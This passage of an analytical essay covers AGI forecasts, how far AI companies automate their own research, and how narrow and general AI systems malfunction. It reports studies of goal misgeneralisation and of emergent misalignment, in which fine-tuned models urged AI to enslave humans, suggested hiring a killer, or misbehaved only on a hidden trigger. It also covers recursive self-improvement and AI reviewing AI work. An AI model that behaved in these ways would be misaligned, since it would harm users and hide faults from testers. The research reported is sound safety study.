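### Forecasts and what they predict

Forecasts of AGI also depend on the definition. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses the Hendrycks score instead. Adam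 Khoja, who helped write that definition, thinks that most of the missing abilities need only ordinary engineering but that long-term memory needs a breakthrough.

| Forecast by | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja, in Khoja and Hiscott | A public model scores above 95 per cent on the Hendrycks definition | End of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |
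| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Experts in surveys that Aguilera Briones cites | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Experts in the same surveys | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The institute's experts allow a 20 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive this century, so their median date implies only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The dates in the last two rows are 69 years apart, which is strange because machines that did every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every job. Experts may expect society to adopt such machines slowly, but the wording of the question probably explains some of the difference too.

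The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, relies heavily on METR's time horizons. In April 2026 it estimated that the horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Growing from 16 to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes seven doublings. That would take 28 months at four months per doubling, or 49 months at METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling. Both figures assume that the trend continues, and they apply to tasks like those in METR's tests. A model with a one-year horizon on such tasks might still be unable to make coffee or do research that experts accept.

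### Impossibility claims and the evidence

The evidence so far counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines won't cope with material absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games that came without instructions, using fewer actions than most people who finished them. Fixed rules govern these games completely, which makes them "logic systems" in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, so they could discount this result. City traffic is not a logic system, because it changes constantly and has people in it, yet Stanford HAI reports that self-driving cars are now in use on a mass scale, with promising early safety records. A machine can therefore cope with at least one complex environment, although this doesn't show that any machine could cope with all the environments people do.

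Fjelland's claim that computers have a poor grasp of cause and effect is also hard to maintain without qualification, since players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover by experiment what causes what. Dreyfus's point about bodily skill has held up better, as robots still struggle in places not set up for them.

Test scores cannot refute some of the other arguments. Even a perfect score on FrontierMath would not contradict Lucas and Penrose, and no test of a fixed size could contradict van Rooij and colleagues' theorem. Neither argument predicts that machines will fail at any particular job.

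The results also leave open whether AGI is achievable. Higher scores are evidence that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because a system that didn't meet them would be less likely to do well on a wide range of tests. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes too far in denying this. But the scores are weak evidence about abilities the tests leave out, and abilities may improve at different rates. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for mathematics rose from 4 points to 10, while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero.

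## Whether AI developers aim beyond narrow, precisely specified tasks

The weaker premise, that developers aim at systems for open-ended tasks and partly succeed, could be false. Developers might settle for many narrow tools, each for a job that somebody can fully describe. We can check this against what the companies say they want, what they sell, what competition rewards and how customers use the products.

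### Flagging transactions and reducing fraud

Suppose a bank wants a program to flag transactions that match a set of rules. One rule covers payments above 5,000 dollars to an account the customer has never paid before, and another covers cards used in two countries within an hour. This task is precisely specified because the rules give one right answer for every transaction, and a programmer can check the program against them before the bank starts using it. If criminals get past the program even though it follows the rules correctly, the fault is in the rules.

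A bank that asks an AI system to reduce fraud gives it an open-ended task, because the bank names an outcome but not the means. The system might block payments, call customers, lower credit limits or close accounts, and criminals will change their methods in response. The bank can't specify the correct action for every situation in advance because nobody can list all the situations.

Many real systems fall between these two. For example, a bank can train a neural network on past transactions that investigators have marked as honest or fraudulent. Nobody can say in advance exactly which new payments the network should flag, so the task isn't precisely specified. But the network can only flag a payment or let it pass, and people decide what happens next. A task can leave open what the right answers are, what means the system may use, or both. "Reduce fraud" leaves both open, and the weaker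 premise is about tasks of that kind.

### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI, the company's stated goal, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its nearer target, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is an automated AI researcher, and the company says it is making "strong progress" toward having one by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions.

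OpenAI says that it has reached an earlier target, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would also have to decide which questions are worth asking, a choice that people make for the intern. Even the intern's tasks are rarely as precise as the bank's rules. "Find out why this training run keeps failing" is a clear request, but nobody knows the answer or the best way to look for it.

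OpenAI wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision. It also says that the benefits of automated research don't mean OpenAI should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little or no human help. These reservations are about speed and control, and don't narrow the task.

Other developers have similar ambitions. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes Anthropic as one of several companies focusing on recursive self-improvement. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax marketed a model as "self-evolving" and claimed the model had done a large share of its own reinforcement-learning research. The supporting tests were internal, and nobody has replicated them.

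Ambitious aims attract investors, so we should also look at what the companies sell. Their main products are general-purpose models, which the European Union's AI Act defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition doesn't mention human-level performance, so a model can meet it while falling far short of AGI. A recital to the Act suggests that a model with a billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by current standards, should normally count if its developer trained it on a large amount of data in the usual way.

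People could still use a general-purpose model only for precisely specified tasks, such as sorting invoices in one office and converting dates in another. Agents are better evidence that developers aim beyond such tasks, because agents choose their own steps toward a result. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people already deploy agents for purposes ranging from sorting email to cyber espionage.

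### How much AI research the companies have automated

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The 3.1 figure includes time when agents run but achieve nothing, and, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

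OpenAI also found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI's role in a piece of work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More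 than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Both companies are measuring themselves. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the result was uncertain. Anthropic based its index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's earlier judgement, in February, of how far its models could automate research rested mainly on a survey of only 16 employees.

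These weaknesses make the exact percentages doubtful, but they matter less for judging the companies' aims. A company that runs 30,000 research and engineering agents at once, as Anthropic says it does, is clearly trying to automate research. It is harder to tell whether the agents succeed at open-ended work or only at the well-defined parts of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models went from about 20 per cent success in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, but the right answers in that test already exist. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude is extremely fast at well-specified experiments but still has large gaps when it has to choose goals.

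However, the weaker premise doesn't require systems to choose their own goals. In an open-ended task, someone else specifies the outcome, as the bank does when it asks for less fraud. An agent that is told to "make this training code run faster" and works out how to do it has succeeded at a modest open-ended task. If even a fraction of the work Anthropic rates at AL4 is like that, developers have partly succeeded.

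### Why competition rewards breadth

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, argue that developers have a strong economic incentive to go beyond narrow AI. A narrow system often needs major changes, or a complete redesign, before it can do a new job. A system that could learn many jobs without much re-engineering would make it far cheaper to replace workers. As machines take over routine work, the remaining work will increasingly require adaptability, which narrow systems lack, so the incentive to build more general systems will grow.

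Sotala and Yampolskiy's main example is a trading algorithm. High-frequency trading programs decide in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Market prices already reflect many kinds of knowledge, so a firm can improve its program by making it faster or by having it combine more kinds of knowledge. A program that trades wheat on past prices alone will tend to lose to one that can also interpret weather forecasts, harvest reports and news of a dock strike. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect traders to adopt most advances toward general AI quickly, with little opportunity for anyone to vet the decisions.

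They think corporate management, warfare and fraud detection would also benefit from as much intelligence as possible. Where opponents use AI against each other, each side may have little choice but to give its own systems more control. A bank that relies on fixed rules will struggle once criminals have software that learns the rules.

AI companies are now under similar pressure in their own research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck, and that Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the law gives the speed-up of the whole project as

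1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Suppose that writing code takes 80 per cent of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20 per cent. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the project becomes only about 3.6 times faster, and review takes up 71 per cent of the remaining time. Even instant code would make the project only five times faster. To go faster than that, developers have to automate review too, and HotHardware reports that Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change. The next bottleneck may be deciding what to build. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

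A company that stops at the easy tasks risks falling behind. A public statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

The trading example suggests only that competition favours programs with broader knowledge, not programs that can act in more ways. The wheat program needs information about weather, farming and labour disputes, but it still only buys and sells wheat.

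### Drexler's alternative to a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) bases his picture of the future of AI on this difference between broad knowledge and broad action. In his model, comprehensive AI services, developers produce a growing collection of systems that each perform a kind of task. Together, these services could eventually do nearly everything people want done, at a superhuman level, without anyone building a single general agent that pursues its own goals. He gives translation as an example of a safe service, since a system with vast knowledge of the world would translate better but would still only translate.

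Drexler argues that general agents "offer no compelling value", since a customer who wants a contract translated and a bridge designed can use a separate service for each. The computer scientist Alan Bundy similarly expects many machines, each good at something narrow. Drexler also denies that competition gives people much incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A trading firm has to let software place its orders because a person would be too slow, but its directors may have weeks to choose which markets to enter, so they can ask an AI system for advice and still decide for themselves.

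OpenAI's internal work fits this picture fairly well at present. eWeek describes people deciding what needs doing while several agents work on bounded parts of it, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. The company's 2028 target departs from this picture, since a system that sets its own research questions would take over some of that work from people.

Sotala and Yampolskiy give a reason to think that a program meant only to advise people may end up making their decisions. They discuss APACHE, which makes medical recommendations to doctors. As doctors come to trust it, they may start following its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge, until the program in effect makes the clinical decisions. The same could happen to the directors of a trading firm who take advice from a program.

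In Drexler's model, one of the services is developing new services, "both narrow and broad", so the collection can expand to tasks nobody had in mind when it began. Developing a service is open-ended, because someone has to find out what customers need and then invent a way to provide it. Drexler expects this work to include AI research, with AI systems speeding up the development of better ones. He accepts that his model brings "ample risks" of its own, and that such services could make it easier to build a dangerous general agent.

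Drexler even describes the whole collection of services as a form of general intelligence. Judged by performance, a comprehensive set of services that worked together would arguably be an AGI. He therefore disagrees with other writers mostly about how developers will organise general ability, and doesn't doubt that they can achieve it.

The AI services in Drexler's model are not precisely specified either. He says that a system can focus strongly on one task without a formal specification of it. For example, nobody can write down the correct translation of every sentence in advance. A translation system is bounded because it can only produce text for someone to read, but that restriction depends on what the developer chooses to sell. A company could instead offer "reduce your bank's fraud" as a service, which is an open-ended task. So Drexler's model gives a reason to doubt that developers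 need a single general agent, but it is compatible with the weaker premise that they aim beyond narrow, precisely specified tasks.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field's pursuit of AGI makes it harder to choose worthwhile goals. They describe six traps, including the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing, and the "goal lottery", in which money or luck leads researchers to adopt a goal with little scientific or social merit. They cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when it develops systems that can earn at least $100 billion in profits. A company could conceivably earn that much from a few excellent narrow products.

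They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They acknowledge that better definitions of AGI might solve the problem, but they think people embrace AGI largely because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word has become too closely associated with hype.

This argument is about what developers should do, and it would have little point if few of them were pursuing AGI. But if "AGI" can mean a level of profit, we can infer little about a company's future system from its promise to build AGI. The weaker premise avoids this problem because it is about the tasks developers set, not the name of their ultimate goal.

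Another of the six traps, "generality debt", nearly describes the weaker premise. Developers fall into it when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off engineering or social decisions. For example, a bank that buys a general-purpose agent and tells it to reduce fraud has put off deciding how many honest customers it is willing to inconvenience. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite the objection that engineers can't easily test a product under standard operating conditions if its makers advertise it for any environment.

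Following their advice would not necessarily make the weaker premise false. Reducing card fraud among elderly customers is a more specific and useful goal to state than "achieve AGI", but it still specifies an outcome without listing the situations a system would face or the means it could use. To return to precisely specified tasks, developers would have to restrict what their systems may do, as well as say more clearly what the systems are for.

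### What people use the systems for

Adoption of AI has so far varied by task and tool. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that coding made up about 44 per cent of the traffic that businesses and developers sent to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, and 36 per cent of use on its public website. Administrative tasks were also common, while education and creative work were much rarer. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March, in which 81 per cent had tried chatbots in their research but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents, which write and run analyses on their own.

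Reliability may be part of the explanation. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude did well at large parts of some jobs, including data entry, which is some of the easiest office work to specify.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports from the same Anthropic study that 77 per cent of companies' use of Claude involved automation, often including "full task delegation". This figure covers only existing customers' use of one company's product, so it doesn't measure how much of the economy's work AI performs. A fully delegated task can also be precisely specified. For example, a bank could hand over the whole job of flagging transactions that match its rules.

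Slow adoption is weak evidence about developers' aims, since companies often build things before many people want them. It is better evidence of how far they have succeeded, and suggests that success outside software is still uneven. If customers kept to precisely specified tasks, the systems would have fewer opportunities to do harm, which affects whether partial success is dangerous enough to support the risk argument.

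But coding, the most common use, is often open-ended. A manager who asks for a shop's website to load faster has specified an outcome, and the programmer, human or AI, has to find the cause and choose a fix. Programmers can usually run the result and see within minutes whether it works, whereas a bank may wait months to learn whether its fraud losses have fallen. This probably helps explain why agents caught on first in software.

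## How malfunction differs between narrow and general systems

What counts as a malfunction, and whether anyone will notice it, depends partly on how much designers can guarantee about a machine. A manager who asks an agent to make a website faster can time the pages afterwards, but nobody can guarantee beforehand what the agent will do to speed them up. Bostrom and Yudkowsky trace how what designers can guarantee changes from a toaster to the chess computer Deep Blue and then to an AGI.

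### From a toaster to an AGI

The designers of a toaster work out what the heating element will do to a slice of bread. They can guarantee how the toaster will behave as long as people use it as expected. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designers' minds and isn't represented in the toaster. If someone puts a cloth in it, the element heats the cloth just as it would heat bread, and the cloth may catch fire. Engineers make a nuclear reactor safe in a similar way. They list events such as a failed valve or an overheating core and design the reactor so that none of these causes a disaster, but they can't guarantee its safety in events they didn't list.

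Deep Blue's programmers couldn't list the best move for every chess position, because there are far too many positions. Even if they had entered the move they thought best for each one, the program would have played no better than they did, and they weren't world champions. So they gave up predicting individual moves, but they could still predict that the program's moves would tend to lead to a win. This guarantee about the outcome was fairly solid, because the rules of chess define exactly what a win is and which moves are legal, and the programmers could test the program by playing games.

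An AGI would work in thousands of contexts, including some that no human has yet encountered. No rulebook defines a good outcome for all of them. Its designers would have to specify something like "act so that the consequences don't harm people", which works only if the system predicts the consequences of its actions. They could then check whether it was looking for solutions that people would call ethical, but they couldn't predict which solution it would find. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designers to an engineer who assures everyone that his airplane is very safe, but doesn't know whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium.

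In outline, the argument is:

1. Designers can guarantee a machine's behaviour only in situations they have foreseen.
2. Without foreseeing the situations, they can guarantee an outcome only if they can define it exactly and test for it.
3. An AGI will meet situations nobody has foreseen, and nobody can define a good outcome exactly for all of them.
4. Therefore designers can make an AGI trustworthy only by verifying what it is trying to do.

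Line 3 also applies to narrower systems, such as a bank's agent told to reduce fraud. Designers therefore face this problem as soon as they give a system an open-ended task, whether or not it matches people at every other task.

Line 4 is too strong, because designers can also restrict what a system is able to do, as in Drexler's example of a service that only translates, or require a person to approve its actions. These measures limit the harm that bad behaviour can do, though they don't guarantee good behaviour. Verifying a system's aims wouldn't guarantee it either, since a system that tries to avoid harm may still cause it by mistake. Verification is also difficult. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves say that if a program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it made a decision, and today's general-purpose models are very large neural networks.

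### Yampolskiy's rule

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) are more pessimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, they generalise from past failures that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They list 16 failures between 1959 and 2016, counting only the first of each kind and leaving out deliberate sabotage. In one, a robot built to grab car parts grabbed and killed a man. In another, a user told a digital assistant to "call me an ambulance", and it began to address the user as Ambulance.

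The list is weak evidence for a claim about every system, because it contains only failures. The same paper mentions that computers learned to play checkers perfectly in 2007. Perfect play is possible because checkers is precisely specified, and a program that plays perfectly can lose only if its code or hardware breaks down.

But if "eventually" has no time limit, the rule hardly needs the list. If a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

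1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent after 10,000 uses and more than 99 per cent after 50,000. The formula doesn't measure how much harm a failure does, and when *p* is small enough, the first failure may be a very long time away. A machine with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day would run for about 2,700 years on average before it failed. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the safety researcher Shrivastava and colleagues as saying that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" when an accident is likely to take longer to happen than the system will be in operation.

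Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also see an exponential trend in their list and predict that failures will become more frequent and more serious. Ten of the 16 cases date from 2015 and 2016. But the paper appeared in 2016, when recent failures were easiest to find and far more AI systems were in use than in 1983, so the trend may partly reflect the growing number of systems.

They claim that an AGI is a "superset" of all narrow AIs and will therefore have all of their failures, along with failures that arise when several of these combine and entirely new "superfailures". They give no argument for this. If an AGI can do every task that narrow systems do, the rule implies that it will sometimes fail at each of them, but not that it will fail in the same ways or as often. The assistant that called its user Ambulance failed because it had too little information about emergencies and ordinary speech.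 A present-day language model would be very unlikely to make that mistake, so breadth can prevent failures as well as add them.

The idea that failures combine is more plausible. A system with 10 abilities has 45 pairs that might interact badly, and one with 100 has 4,950, so testers soon run out of time to try them all.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also say that people can recover from the failures of narrow AI, which may lead to the loss of money, privacy or sometimes a life. They say we have only one chance to get AGI safety right, because a single failure of a *superintelligent* system could be an existential catastrophe. But a machine that performs about as well as a person isn't a superintelligence, and people recover from one another's mistakes all the time. The claim that there is only one chance needs further premises about how powerful the system is and whether anyone can stop it.

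### Four points of comparison

Narrow and general systems tend to malfunction differently in four respects, though there are exceptions to each.

| | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| How far the effects spread | To whatever its few outputs control | To anything it can affect through many kinds of action |
| Whether competence survives the fault | Usually not, since it has no useful skills outside its domain | Often, since it can still plan and adapt |
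| How people notice the fault | They compare its output with a known right answer | They may have to judge what it is trying to do, because the result can look like success |
| Whether people can reverse it | Usually, by switching it off and using something else | Harder once it has acted in many places |

It can be hard to estimate how far the effects of a fault in a narrow system will spread. Williams and Yampolskiy say that the harm current AI can do is limited to the "power that we put directly in their control", but they show that people may disagree about how much power that is. For example, suppose an AI component controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. One engineer might say that the worst it can do is stop production for a day, because a backup system would take over. Another might point out that the backup could fail too, which would destroy the core. A third might add that the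 containment could also fail, and a meltdown might then harm millions of people.

Faults in narrow systems can also be hard to notice. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose program recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The program is never given the applicants' race, yet its approval rate for Black applicants steadily falls. No single decision looks wrong, so the fault appears only in the statistics. If people can inspect how the program works, an auditor may discover that it relies on applicants' addresses, including previous addresses in poor neighbourhoods. The auditor may never find the reason if the program is a complicated neural network.

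Whether people can reverse a fault depends as much on how a system is used as on the system itself. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, operators can intervene in time only if the AI's output takes some time to have effects and they can see the system's state, are paying attention, and are able to correct the problem. Automation tends to weaken several of these conditions at once, because operators watch a reliable system less closely and lose practice at doing the job themselves, as can happen to drivers of self-driving cars. A narrow program that a hospital cannot run without may therefore be harder to switch off than a general assistant that nobody depends on.

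### Narrow faults with grave effects

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. This was a capability failure, a malfunction in which a system does its task badly. The system had one narrow task, and failing at it was dangerous because its warnings went to a chain of command that controlled nuclear weapons. In 2010, complex stock-trading software caused what Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call a "trillion dollar flash crash". Trading programs can do this without any general ability, because they only have to trade fast in a market where other programs react to them.

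Williams and Yampolskiy explain how such failures happen using the theory of "normal accidents", which Charles Perrow published in 1984. Perrow argued that if a system is tightly coupled, meaning that its parts depend strongly on one another, and those parts interact in complex ways, it will sooner or later have an accident that its operators can't understand as it unfolds. Automated stock trading is one of Williams and Yampolskiy's examples of tight coupling with short delays. Such a system can seem normal and then fail catastrophically before anyone realises that something is wrong.

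Alan Bundy, who expects AI to remain a collection of narrow machines, thinks the real threats come from AI that is "too dumb, not too smart", as he writes in Communications of the ACM. People see a program beat a world-class Go player and infer that it must be clever in other ways, as a human champion would probably be. They then trust such programs outside the programs' areas of expertise. For example, a medical program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it wasn't built to diagnose. Bundy says mistakes like this endanger individuals but not humanity, unless people are foolish enough to let a dumb machine launch weapons of mass destruction.

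He thinks the United States came close to doing that. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which satellites would detect Soviet missile launches and lasers would destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no person could have checked its decisions. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that it would most likely respond to a false alarm and start the war it was meant to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already set off missile warnings, but in those cases a person was there to stop any retaliation.

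Bundy's examples show that a machine can endanger many people without having general ability or a goal of its own. They don't show that smarter machines would be safe. Software that was better at recognising the moon might well have issued fewer missile warnings, which is a reason to make such software more competent at its task, but a system can also be very competent at something nobody wanted. Bundy also proposes that AI systems should model their own limits and warn users when a task falls outside them. This would help when a diagnosis program meets an unfamiliar disease, but much less when a system is performing well in pursuit of the wrong goal.

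### Competent failure in a simple game

A goal failure is a malfunction in which the system competently pursues something its designers did not want. The classic demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained a system to play a video game called CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which rewards the system when it does well. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score.

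During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had always led to the same reward as getting the coin during training, and it was apparently easier to learn.

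Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall instead by making the end wall passable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. In another game, an agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. They trained it where keys were scarce and tested it where keys were plentiful. In the tests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

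To separate this kind of failure from ordinary incompetence, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. One is that an agent pursuing some goal produced the path, which has probability *p*ₐ(τ). The other is that a device following a fixed rule without a goal produced it, which has probability *p*_d(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and yet, on average,

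*p*ₐ(τ) > *p*_d(τ).

In a small grid where the researchers could calculate both probabilities, a path that led straight to the goal's old location had a 99.99 per cent chance of coming from a goal-directed agent, while a path that got stuck had a 7 per cent chance. The researchers admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for complex environments.

Narrow systems can have goal failures too. The CoinRun agent could do nothing except play one video game, and it still played competently while pursuing the wrong goal. General systems also have many ordinary capability failures, such as when a language model makes up a reference. The second row of the table above therefore describes only a tendency.

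The designers had also specified the reward correctly, since they wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for nothing else. The agent learned a different goal because pursuing either one earned the same reward in its training levels. So a goal failure can happen even without the problem that many arguments about AI risk stress, which is that people can't write down exactly what they want.

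The problem was easy to fix once the researchers knew about it. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a different learning algorithm produced an agent with the intended goal even though the coin was always at the right in training, but this agent went on learning in the test levels, where it got no information about rewards. Developers can easily guess that the coin's position matters in a game, but they would find it much harder to vary every relevant feature in training for an open-ended task.

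Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than capability failure, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. But the 1983 false alarm shows how bad an accident could be. Competence makes a goal failure dangerous only if the system can affect something that matters. The CoinRun agent was harmless because all it could do was move a character around a screen.

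### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, a fault found in language models, has no real counterpart in a system that does only one thing. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported and named it in February 2025, and they describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any comment about the flaw. The model learned the task well, and more than 80 per cent of the code it then wrote was insecure.

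Its answers to questions unrelated to programming also changed. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a killer. On a set of selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

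Betley and colleagues ran several control experiments. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. So the flaws in the code can't explain the change by themselves. The researchers suspect that the change depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal, as though the model learned to be the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its user. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports.

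A language model uses the same network for code, medicine and conversation, so training it for one task can change how it performs the others. If a bank trains a fraud detector on badly labelled transactions, the detector will flag the wrong payments, but it can't start giving violent advice about marriage. This difference gives some support to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's prediction that general systems will have new kinds of failure, although the evidence came years later.

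The fault is also easy to miss. A company that fine-tuned a model to write code would probably test its code, but might not check its answers on other subjects. Betley and colleagues even produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would see nothing wrong. The damage may not be very hard to reverse, though. Further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced it, even when those examples came from a different narrow subject.

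Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied considerably between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which answers would become misaligned afterwards. Betley and colleagues used another AI model to judge the answers in their tests, and they warn that these tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. A model might say that AI should rule the world without trying to bring that about.

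Some researchers regard emergent misalignment as different from goal misgeneralisation, because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and serves no particular goal. It isn't quite a capability failure either, since the model still writes coherent answers and does what its additional training taught it. So goal misgeneralisation and capability failure don't cover everything that can go wrong with a general system.

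### Whether failures follow a goal

If general systems mostly fail erratically, the picture of a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal may be misleading. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure this. They ask a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose one bathroom scale always reads 3 kilograms too high, while another reads 3 kilograms too high half the time and 3 kilograms too low the other half. The average squared error is 9 for both, but it is all bias for the first scale and all variance for the second. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first scale and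 1 for the second. A model that steadily pursued a wrong goal would have low error-incoherence.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was true even among attempts at the same problem, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time they asked it the same question about being disconnected. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions but tended to err less consistently on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

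Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of an unwanted goal. If so, general systems would behave more like Bundy's dumb machines. But there are several reasons to be cautious about this forecast.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a new one has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 15. The new model is less erratic and its total error is 20 instead of 100, but its error-incoherence is 0.75, up from 0.4.

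Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is impractical when a system acts in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

The most serious limitation is that the measurements required tasks with known right answers, for which Hägele and colleagues believe the objective was specified properly. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more consistently. The researchers worry about this, and expect bias from a poorly specified training objective to dominate as other sources of error shrink. Their results are therefore least informative about open-ended tasks, where specifying the objective is hardest. The models they tested also date from 2025, and agents can now work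 for much longer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

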